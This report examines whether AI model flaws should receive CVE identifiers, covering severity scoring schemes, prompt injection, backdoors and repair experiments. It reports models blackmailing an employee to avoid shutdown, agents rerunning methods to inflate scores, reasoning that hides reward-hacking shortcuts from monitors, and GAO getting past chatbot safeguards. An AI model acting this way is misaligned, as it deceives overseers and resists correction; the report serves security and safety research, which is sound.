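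The number of entries could therefore grow quickly. Spring and colleagues expected several orders of magnitude more IDs for models than for algorithms, but no more than several hundred a year, compared with about 20,000 for all products in 2019. They seem to have assumed that CNAs would assign IDs only to prominent models. At the time, every known trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so in principle every machine learning system would be released with an open CVE entry and no fix. They saw some value in that as a warning, but it would give buyers little help in choosing between systems because every system would carry it.

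They also worried about researchers' reactions. A scientist who thinks a CVE ID damages their reputation might stop sharing models, especially if nobody can say which line of code to change. Machine learning researchers also tend to publish attacks without notifying anyone first, which conflicts with coordinated disclosure. The medical device field offered some encouragement, because manufacturers and security teams there had gradually learned to work together.

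### How the CVSS score reached 10.0

CERT/CC left the score for VU#425163 blank, so Spring and colleagues calculated one using CVSS version 3.1. The scorer answers eight questions and assumes a "reasonable worst case". The weights below come from the published CVSS formula.

| Question | Answer | Reason | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| From where can someone attack? | Network | Some classifiers accept input over the internet | 0.85 |
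| How complex is the attack? | Low | Attackers can automate it | 0.77 |
| What access do they need first? | None | Some systems accept input from anyone | 0.85 |
| Must a user do something? | No | The attacker supplies the input | 0.85 |
| Can the effects spread beyond the flawed part? | Yes | A fooled classifier can misdirect a car or robot | changes the formula |
| Harm to confidentiality | None | Set aside for the example | 0 |
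| Harm to integrity | High | The output is wrong | 0.56 |
| Harm to availability | High | A misdirected car could crash | 0.56 |

The three kinds of harm combine into 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.56) = 0.8064. Because the effects can spread, the formula turns this into an impact value:

7.52 × (0.8064 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.8064 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 5.76

The ease of attack is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89. The formula adds the two values, multiplies the sum by 1.08 to get about 10.4, and caps the result at 10.0. Ghost's SQL injection bug scored 9.4.

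Much of this result comes from the instruction to assume a reasonable worst case. That instruction works for a program with a known purpose, but an algorithm can be part of almost anything, so the score based on the car crash applies to every other use as well. If the same flaw occurs in an application that sorts holiday photographs, and the harm to integrity is low, availability is unaffected and the effects do not spread, the formula gives 5.3, in the "medium" range.

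Spring and colleagues found the score of 10.0 out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities. They could not tell whether the flaw was that severe or CVSS was unsuitable, but they suspected CVSS, because people who secure industrial equipment, medical devices and robots had already complained that it fit their fields poorly. Scoring a trained model instead of an algorithm would help only a little. They expected most flaws in trained models to score above 9.0 too, since people also use one model for many purposes.

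MD5's severity scores partly support their suspicion. INCIBE lists a score of 5.0 under CVSS version 2, while Ubuntu gives the same algorithm 9.8 under version 3.

Spring and colleagues preferred Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which some of them had helped to design. It replaces the single score with a decision tree, where the answers to a few questions lead to an action such as waiting or patching at once. CISA now adds SSVC values to CVE records. CIRCL's *CVE-2004-2761 (GCVE-0-2004-2761)* (2009), a page from Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists the values for MD5 as no known exploitation, an automatable attack and total technical impact. Each organisation can combine these values with what it knows about its own systems.

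### Later attempts to score AI flaws

Before the CERT/CC note appeared, Microsoft published guidance by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) on triaging machine learning flaws. The company announced a more formal scheme in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). The scheme is a table in which the assessor finds the type of vulnerability, then the damage it allows, and reads off a severity without arithmetic.

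Microsoft rates an input manipulation flaw critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges without any action by the user. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to important. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft calls the flaw a content-related issue and assesses it separately, under its principles for responsible AI. It treats prompt injection the same way. Microsoft rates tampering with training data critical if the model makes decisions about other users or shows them content, but low if the tampering affects only the attacker.

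This avoids the single worst case that troubled Spring and colleagues. A face-recognition lock that opens for an impostor would probably be rated critical, while a mislabelled holiday photograph would be a content-related issue. The road-sticker attack fits the table badly, because making a car change lanes neither leaks data nor performs an action on another user's behalf. Microsoft designed the table for its own software and online services, where accounts and data matter most.

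OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its guidance on web security, published version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) in March 2026. It covers agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or databases. The assessor starts with a CVSS version 4.0 score and rates ten properties of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. These properties are its autonomy, tools, control through ordinary language, awareness of context, variability, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, contact with other agents and ability to modify itself. Then:

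uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if neither is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an agent that can write and run code inside a company. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the ten ratings add up to 9.0, so the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 ≈ 0.52 and the final score is 9.9.

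The uplift matters more when the initial score is low. OWASP mentions a flaw whose score rises from 2.1 to 7.1, which requires ratings that add up to about 6.5. In such a case, it advises the owner to restrict the agent, because patching the technical flaw would leave most of the risk in place. That advice would also suit a model whose weaknesses nobody can patch.

OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, but with strong protections the agent in the example would score 6.6, well below its initial 9.4. OWASP calls the 0.67 figure provisional and warns against averaging scores or comparing them by decimals. Variability is only one of ten properties, so moving from fully predictable to highly variable behaviour adds at most about half a point to a flaw that starts at 5.0. The formula does not include a failure rate. It also rates a particular agent, so an assessor would have to choose a product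 before using it on an algorithm.

*CORTEX* (2025), an academic proposal, does include likelihood, which it multiplies by impact. It adjusts the result for regulation, technical exposure and the place of use, then runs many random simulations to show how uncertain the score is and how bad rare outcomes could be. This kind of calculation could use measured failure rates, if any exist.

Anthropic published an early draft in 2026 of a severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. According to Quartz (2026), it is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Assessors rate four things:

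- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many different hacking tasks it works on;
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack;
- how easily attackers can find out about it.

The sum gives a provisional level from 0 to 4. Assessors may raise this level, for example if no mitigation will be available soon, but may not lower it. An attack with unreliable results gets a lower first rating, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful ones. The scale therefore partly accounts for how often an attack works, but does not require a measured rate.

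A jailbreak's severity on this scale can change even if the model stays the same. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious when no other tool could find Log4Shell. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output gives attackers nothing new and the severity level is zero. A CVSS base score, by contrast, describes the flaw and is not meant to change as other tools improve.

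### The gradient descent case under the current rules

The rules now in force, version 4.2.0, would still allow CERT/CC to assign an ID to VU#425163, but both sides would have new arguments.

| Issue | Version 3.0 (2020) | Version 4.2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier calls it a vulnerability | CNAs must agree | CNAs should agree |
| No security impact | No specific rule | Should not count as a vulnerability |
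| Bypassing imperfect detection | No specific rule | Should not count, with exceptions |
| Change over time makes something insecure | No specific rule | May count as a new vulnerability |
| No fix available | No specific rule | Should still get an ID |
| No secure way to use a specification | One ID | One ID |

The MD5 precedent is stronger now because the CVE Program's rules cite CVE-2004-2761 as an example of a vulnerability that arises when the world changes, in this case through faster computers. Faster computers did not make gradient descent easier to fool, but its uses changed. Spring and colleagues make the same point about stickers on stop signs, which became a danger for machine learning only once cars began to drive themselves. The new rule covers "sociotechnical" changes, which can include the arrival of self-driving cars.

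The analysts' complaint that nobody can fix the flaw is also weaker now as an argument about the rules, because a CNA should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists, and should do so in doubtful cases. Organisations with patching deadlines still face as much difficulty as they did in 2020.

Opponents of an ID could cite the rule, which the program reworded for version 4.2.0, that getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not by itself count as a vulnerability. This rule seems to apply directly to spam filters and malware detectors, since everyone knows they miss some bad items. The rule makes an exception for techniques that are "fundamentally ineffective", and according to CERT/CC's note, an adversary who can interact with the classifier can always fool it. Whether that makes classifiers fundamentally ineffective is debatable, because most of them work well when nobody is attacking.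 The rule also appears to cover only security tools, which would exclude a car's lane recognition.

A record would still have to identify at least one affected product, and gradient descent probably does not qualify as one. The CVE Program's older *CVE Counting Rules* allowed IDs for anything made of code and for the standards on which code is designed. MD5 has a published standard, but gradient descent is a mathematical method that nobody has standardised. CERT/CC could name some widely used products that contain affected classifiers, but it would then have to show a security impact in each one.

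The product in CVE-tee would be easy to name. The main dispute would be over how the detector is used. If it guards a building, the supplier could decline an ID because the shirt defeats imperfect detection. If it tells a delivery robot where people are standing, the same shirt could lead to an injury, so the case for an ID is stronger. A supplier might also cite the rule that physical attacks normally do not count, but the rule's examples concern theft, damage and access to hardware, and the wearer of the shirt does not touch the hardware.

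Fixing the model could also lead to more CVE records. Suppose the developer retrains the detector until it recognises people in that shirt, and someone then prints a new pattern that defeats it. Under the current rules, a CNA may treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability or keep the existing ID. One CNA could therefore publish a new record for every successful pattern, while another could keep a single record open for as long as the model is in use.

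## Arguments over whether statistical behaviour is a vulnerability

The CVE rules give each CNA considerable freedom over trained models, and people who work on the scheme disagree about how to use it. In late 2024 or early 2025, the programme's AI working group asked its members in which cases they would assign an ID, and the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025). By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products. It told the board that most problems arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

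### NVIDIA's case for numbering the software around the model

The chip maker NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that a CVE ID for an individual model usually identifies the wrong component. A model is a file of numbers that does nothing until a framework, the software that runs models, loads it. NVIDIA therefore looks for vulnerabilities in the framework and in the application built on it. It regards memorised training data, bias and susceptibility to manipulated inputs as statistical properties of models that application developers have to allow for.

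NVIDIA proposes two tests for a model CVE:

- Has the model failed its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem unique to this model, so that an ID would help users identify and remedy it?

NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to copy it, extract training data or fool it, so a CVE ID would only record what is true of all models.

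The first test depends on what "intended" means. If a model's intended function is just to calculate outputs from its weights, no model ever fails, because a jailbroken model also calculates correctly. But Ghost's server also ran its code exactly as written when it disclosed the administrators' keys, and people call that a bug because Ghost's programmers intended something else. A jailbreak likewise defeats the intention of a developer who trained a model to refuse certain requests. NVIDIA has a better argument on the security half of the test, since a forbidden answer might not harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. However, its summary of the CVE definition omits the half about security policy, which has been in the CVE Program's rules since at least August 2024.

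NVIDIA supports its position with an analogy to blind SQL injection. In this attack, the website never displays the database's contents, but the attacker can infer them one bit at a time by asking yes-or-no questions and observing how the page responds. The database works as designed, and the application is at fault for passing the questions on. By the same reasoning, an application that exposes a model to hostile queries is at fault for failing to control or detect them.

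The analogy works well for model theft, in which an attacker sends many queries and trains a copy on the answers. The operator can limit the number of queries and withhold the detailed probability scores that make copying easier. The analogy also works for malicious code hidden in a model file, because a safer file format removes the danger.

Prompt injection is a worse fit because a language model, unlike a database, has no reliable way to separate commands from data. According to *CWE 1427*, CIRCL's copy of the CWE entry on prompt injection, developers design these models to treat all instructions as legitimate. If a database failed to separate commands from data no matter what the programmer did, customers would presumably blame the database.

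The analogy also fits memorised training data poorly. NVIDIA wants developers to handle memorisation at the system level and mentions differential privacy as one method. But differential privacy usually adds noise during training, so that no single record has much influence on the weights. This changes the model itself, so only the model's trainer can apply it. A company that has downloaded the finished weights can filter the output but cannot change how the weights were trained.

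NVIDIA's second test is harder to dismiss. CERT/CC's analysts also worried that an ID for gradient descent would not help anyone choose or repair a product. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) report that participants at a July 2026 forum found gaps in product mapping, identifiers and assignment in existing CVE records, which confuse the people who use the data. But an ID can be useful without a patch. Under the 2024 rules, a CNA should assign one when people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk. An ID might help a hospital decide which records to show a model, for example, if the CVE record included information specific to that model.

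NVIDIA allows one exception, for backdoors. An attacker can create a backdoor by adding examples to the training data that teach a model to respond in a chosen way to a hidden trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small mark in a picture. NVIDIA accepts that a file of poisoned weights is "a discrete, trackable artifact" and may deserve a CVE ID, although it thinks checks on where models and data come from will often work better. Under the CVE rules, a CNA may similarly treat a product as a vulnerability if someone has modified it to be malicious.

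Limiting the exception to deliberate backdoors is odd, because most CVE records describe accidental flaws. If a quirk in the training data gave a model an equally reliable trigger, users would face the same danger and could identify the bad file just as easily.

NVIDIA has a mixed interest in the outcome. It publishes both models and frameworks, and it is a CNA for its own products. Its proposal would keep CVE IDs off its models but leave them on its frameworks, which already receive them.

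### Judging by the outcome

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes an opposing view, in which only the outcome determines whether a flaw is a vulnerability. On this view, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works by SQL injection or prompt injection. AI flaws then need no special treatment, because suppliers already have rules about leaked data.

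NVIDIA's position and the outcome view would lead to the same result in many cases. One record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* concerns GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss tasks. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. That leak satisfies the outcome view, and the record satisfies NVIDIA's position because it lists versions of GitLab's own software, so nobody had to decide whether the language model was at fault.

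The two views differ more when an application has no good way to protect its users. Under the CVE rule on inherited flaws, the number of IDs depends on whether the underlying product can be used securely. For data theft, a secure way to use the model often exists, though it is less convenient. For example, an email assistant that cannot write to strangers cannot forward private messages to them, even if someone fools it. But when a model explains how to make a poison, the answer itself is harmful, and an application that displays answers can only filter them imperfectly. Forbidden answers are therefore a stronger reason to assign the ID to the model, even though they are less like a traditional security breach.

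Piao and colleagues suggest that part of what is new about AI is how much people expect suppliers to prevent. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. Suppliers also object that they have no remedy. OpenAI argues that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google has described abuse risks as often inherent to the product. The lack of a remedy may be a good reason not to pay for reports, but it doesn't determine whether a security violation took place.

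### Hardware flaws with CVE IDs

NVIDIA writes that CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". The CVE Program has not held hardware to that standard. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits the way modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it touched leave traces in a small, fast memory called the cache. An attacker can work out secret data from those traces by measuring how long memory takes to respond.

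During a Spectre attack, the processor works as its designers intended, but the two original variants of Spectre still have CVE IDs, CVE-2017-5753 and CVE-2017-5715. Suppliers could not remove the guessing that Spectre exploits without making processors much slower, so they blocked particular routes of attack, and researchers kept finding others. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) note in *Securing AI* that the fixes for Spectre and a related flaw, Meltdown, came slowly and reduced computers' speed.

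Rowhammer is closer still to a statistical flaw. Memory chips store data as electrical charges arranged in rows. A program that reads some rows repeatedly and fast enough can disturb the neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. Attackers have used these flips to take control of a computer. The bits that flip, and the number of reads needed to flip them, vary from chip to chip.

The IDs for Rowhammer give some support to each side, because the CVE program has assigned them to both the memory chips and the surrounding software for the same physical effect. CVE-2015-0565 names the software, as NVIDIA would recommend. It covers Google's Native Client, a system for running programs safely inside a browser, which allowed an instruction that made the attack possible. CVE-2020-10255 covers the memory chips. Researchers had found a way around the chips' built-in protection against Rowhammer.

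These cases show that a flaw can receive a CVE ID even if it can be only partly mitigated or the component works as designed. They are weaker support for assigning CVE IDs to jailbreaks. Spectre and Rowhammer let attackers read or alter other people's data, which getting a model to give a forbidden answer usually does not. Their CVE records were also useful because customers could check which processor or memory they had and install any available protection.

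### Why gullible people have no CVE ID

The outcome view also has a problem, because people can be tricked into leaking data just as software can. A caller who pretends to be a customer, for example, might persuade a clerk to read out that customer's address. The trick works on some clerks and not on others, and training makes it work less often without stopping it altogether. Nobody would assign a CVE ID to the clerk or to human gullibility, so a bad outcome can't be enough to make something a vulnerability.

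The CVE definition covers only products, so it excludes a human clerk. A model is a product, or at least part of one. It has a supplier, who can withdraw it, and usually a version. The comparison with people therefore doesn't justify excluding models.

Comparing a model to a person who can be tricked suggests where protection might work best. Banks assume that some employees will fall for a trick, so they require a second signature on large payments. The CVE Program assigns IDs to software flaws that make people easier to deceive, such as a browser bug that lets a malicious site display a false address. In both cases the fix is made to the system around the person. NVIDIA's advice to put controls around a model is sensible for the same reason, whether or not the model has a CVE ID.

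### Four differences from ordinary vulnerabilities

Lohn and Hoffman wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. They asked how disclosure should change for machine learning and found four ways in which vulnerabilities there tend to differ from ordinary ones. They did not try to settle the definition of a vulnerability.

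One argument is that patches are expensive and incomplete. In a competition to protect image classifiers from manipulated pictures, the winning entry needed additional training on over a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and manipulated pictures still fooled it more than half the time. When OpenAI found a bug affecting its language model GPT-3, it decided that the problem did not justify the estimated $4.6 million cost of retraining.

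As a result, many systems remain in use with vulnerabilities that their suppliers know about. Leaving them unfixed is sometimes right, because a defence against one attack can make another easier. For example, protecting a classifier against pictures that hide a tank may help attackers make it report tanks that aren't there. Lohn and Hoffman also cite a British government policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one of many flaws brings no benefit. If governments applied this reasoning to machine learning, users might never hear about the risks.

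Vulnerabilities can also be specific to one user. A phone's face recognition adapts to its owner, so a picture that unlocks one phone may fail on another of the same type. Security teams then cannot tell from a version number who is affected. This problem has become less common since 2022 because many people now send requests to the same hosted language model, where one jailbreak may work for all of them. Companies that retrain a downloaded model still have the problem.

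Lohn and Hoffman thought demonstration attacks on machine learning were less dangerous than they looked. A pattern painted on a missile launcher has to fool a camera from every angle, because a single clear frame can reveal the launcher. Lohn and Hoffman therefore recommended publishing more demonstrations so that users could test their own systems.

That advice looks riskier for today's language models, because someone using a chatbot can fail many times and needs only one good answer, while the missile launcher needs a disguise that never fails. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO staff set off the safeguards on all four platforms, got past them with common techniques and obtained feasible attack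 plans, each in less than 12 hours.

Lohn and Hoffman expected responsibility for security to shift from suppliers to users. They wanted disclosures to reach users directly and to emphasise mitigations over patches. A public record of an unpatchable flaw could serve that purpose, but only if it included steps users could take to reduce their risk.

### RAND's search through the parts of a system

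In July 2026 the research organisation RAND published a more systematic attempt to find such flaws, *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026). It examines where and how vulnerabilities arise in each component of generative AI systems, from the training data and tokenization (splitting text into pieces a model can process) through the network's layers of calculation to the interfaces that people use. It identifies 31 classes of vulnerability, most of which differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws.

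*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to RAND's. It labels 85 papers by the main attack each one describes and merges 23 candidate categories into 13 over three rounds. A list built from attacks contains only problems that someone has already written about. RAND's method can find a weakness that nobody has tried to exploit, but someone then has to show that an attacker could use it. Both lists consist of types of weakness, so they are closer to CWE than to CVE.

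Alhajjar and colleagues found the greatest overall risk in training data. Someone who gets text into a training set can plant a behaviour that persists in every product built on the model. If the developer later finds and deletes the planted documents, the weights already trained on them do not change. The developer has to train the model again, or train it further and hope the behaviour disappears.

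The context window, which holds all the text a model can take into account at once, is also exposed. It usually contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. An attacker who can insert text there may be able to override the rest. Developers can mark where their instructions end and other material begins, but the model follows these boundaries only because of its training, and it may sometimes ignore them.

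RAND also highlights retrieval, in which an application searches a collection of documents and copies relevant passages into the context window. If a company's assistant searches an internal wiki, an attacker who can edit one page can plant instructions there and wait for somebody to ask a question that brings up the page, without contacting the victim. The company can delete the page and restrict who may edit the wiki, but the model would remain as likely to follow the next planted passage.

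Many of the 31 classes are therefore only partly patchable. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend treating some of them as structural risks, to be managed through system design, monitoring and limits on use. They add that ordinary computers also have lasting architectural weaknesses, which fits the history of Spectre, and they call for clear criteria for cataloguing AI weaknesses within existing schemes. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, likewise calls for connecting existing schemes with newer catalogues of AI risks, although it places attacks such as data poisoning outside the scope of CVE.

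A CVE entry for a structural risk would face the same objection as one for gradient descent, because nobody could ever close it. The CWE entry that CERT/CC's analysts preferred would suit the class as a whole, and CVE records would cover only particular products in which someone has shown a security impact. The record for the wiki assistant could then state which version would send out private files in response to a planted passage.

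### Security, specificity, reproducibility and repair

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four questions as one: whether a behaviour is a security matter, whether it is specific to one product, whether others can reproduce it and whether the supplier can fix it. The outcome view covers only security. NVIDIA's tests cover security and specificity, and its phrase about fixable weaknesses adds the question of whether a fix is possible. The CVE rules call for a security impact, a named product and reasonable evidence, but not a fix.

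The answers vary independently of one another:

| Case | Security matter? | Specific to one product? | Reproducible? | Fixable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a model | Yes | Yes, including copies | Yes, if the trigger is known | By replacing the file |
| Jailbreak | Disputed | Often not | In a share of attempts | Particular wordings only |
| Memorised phone number | If the number was private | Mostly | Usually | By retraining without it |
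| Biased classifier | Usually not | Yes | Over many decisions | Often, in large part |

Backdoors are the easiest case for assigning a CVE ID. A tester who knows the trigger can demonstrate the backdoor in a few attempts, and users can check whether they have the poisoned file by comparing digital fingerprints. Finding an unknown trigger is much harder, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a model is clean. Replacing the file fixes the problem for the user even if nobody can remove the backdoor from the weights.

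How broadly a report describes a jailbreak determines which models it covers and whether a developer can fix the problem. A particular wording may work on one version of one model, and a record of it would soon be out of date because the developer can train that version to refuse it. No developer has a patch for the general susceptibility to jailbreaks, which affects every platform GAO tested, and a record of it would describe nearly all language models.

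A chatbot might give out a private person's phone number that appeared in its training data. If the number came from confidential customer files, this is a loss of confidentiality. If it came from a public web page, a CNA might see a privacy problem but no security breach. Unlike most model outputs, a single correct answer is strong evidence that the model memorized the number. Even with the area code known, a random guess at the remaining seven digits of a US number would be right only about once in ten million tries. The tester still has to rule out that the model looked the number up online or read it earlier in the conversation. A filter that blocks the number is a mitigation, since the weights still contain it.

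An example of the biased classifier is a lending model that rejects 35% of applicants from one town and 30% of equally qualified applicants from another. By the formula used earlier for comparing two versions of a model, an auditor would need about 1,370 applications from each town for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The bias belongs to one trained model, others can confirm it, and the lender may be able to remove most of it by retraining the model or adjusting the cut-off for approval. But no attacker gains anything and no data leak, so under the CVE rules it should not receive an ID. The answer could be different for another product. If a face-recognition lock wrongly admits strangers from one ethnic group more often than others, a burglar can exploit that bias by recruiting an accomplice from that group.

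## Experiments on whether model flaws can be fixed

A developer can try to stop a behaviour by training the model further or putting a filter around it. Measuring the effect of either requires comparing failure rates before and after, both on cases that resemble the training material and on unfamiliar ones. Several teams published such comparisons in 2026. Nearly all of the evidence comes from Anthropic, Google or researchers working with them, so the companies were largely testing their own models and methods.

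### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes did serious harm when a fictional scenario gave them a reason to. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that the employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Nobody attacks the model in this scenario, so the behaviour is a flaw in the broad sense. Repairing it still raises the same problems as repairing a security vulnerability.

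Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train the behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Their three tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, it did so in 22% of test runs on average. The researchers compared several sets of training material, measuring their size in tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes.

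| Extra training material | Amount | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also gives ethical reasons | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

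The first set had a surprisingly small effect, given that all of its roughly 10,000 conversations showed an AI turning down an opportunity much like those in the tests. Adding reasons helped far more. The advice conversations looked much less like the tests, but they worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas and used about 1/28 as much text.

The methods differed more outside the three tests. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits, which look for a wider range of problems. The model trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score in an older version of those audits. Anthropic had already released a model with the narrower repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had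 the broader training.

A narrow repair like this resembles a patch for Ghost that blocks only the exact request a tester sent. The repair also makes the test less useful, because a good score is then only weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such repairs risky for this reason, but they consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as susceptibility to one specific jailbreak.

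A programmer can usually explain why a patch works, but Kutasov and colleagues say they lack a full explanation for several of their findings. They think the advice conversations teach ethical reasoning, and one result supports them. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's written principles, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training. They also found that Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so a tester who used only the name Claude would have underestimated the problem.

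In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about AIs that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories related to blackmail.

### Ten failures in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to fix ten failures in open models. The failures included deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection, privacy violations and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The models had about 2 to 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The agents could keep working for up to 48 hours.

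Chen and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

(score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 with training has closed half the gap to 1.0. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, so even the best result left some failures in place.

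The gains carried over to new tests better than those from the narrow repair of Claude. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method also outscored the untrained model on a standard test that the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then had another AI try to provoke each failure in simulated conversations of one, three and five turns. The repaired models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

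The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, which seems to explain much of this success. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap; the negative figure means the model did worse than before the repair. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also achieved almost no average improvement on the tests they had not seen.

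The agents also outperformed 28 experienced safety researchers. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the researchers' proposals. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck probably raised it.

Some agents tried to exploit that luck. A monitoring model detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods, and in 26 of these cases the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score. A supplier that tests a repair repeatedly and publishes only the best result would overstate the repair's success in the same way.

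### What the repairs cost

A model can pass a jailbreak test by refusing nearly everything, so Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 95.2% of the gap and the accepted ones only 43.1%, so the rejected methods would have ranked higher on the jailbreak score alone. In the worst case, the model answered 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

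All ten reported methods also lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, such as a request for a particular format. For five failures, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, the drop was 9.5 to 12.0 percentage points. The methods still passed the check on general ability because, with 200 test questions, it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The repairs seem likely to have made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Any single drop could be chance, but all ten scores fell, which would happen only about once in 1,000 times if each score were equally likely to rise or fall. The real probability is higher because the ten comparisons use the same questions and only five different starting models. The check covered only instructions, mathematics and general knowledge, so the models may also have lost other abilities.

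Repairing one failure can also worsen another. So when Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its safety training, they rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten failures. The best remaining method closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model.

### When the visible sign disappears first

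Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misbehaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected this written reasoning. A shortcut means satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that recognises the grader's test questions and returns stored answers.

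*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

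In a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports Google's view that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence about the 26% rise, since a model may find more shortcuts as training continues even without the penalty.

A developer who judged this repair by reading the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour became more common, and would have found later shortcuts harder to detect. Testers have to examine the model's solutions to check such a repair.

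### Filters around a model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that monitor a conversation and block harmful content. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The classifiers focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and other safeguards handle most other kinds of misuse.

In automated tests of the first generation of filters, Anthropic found that jailbreaks succeeded against Claude 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters increased computing costs by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

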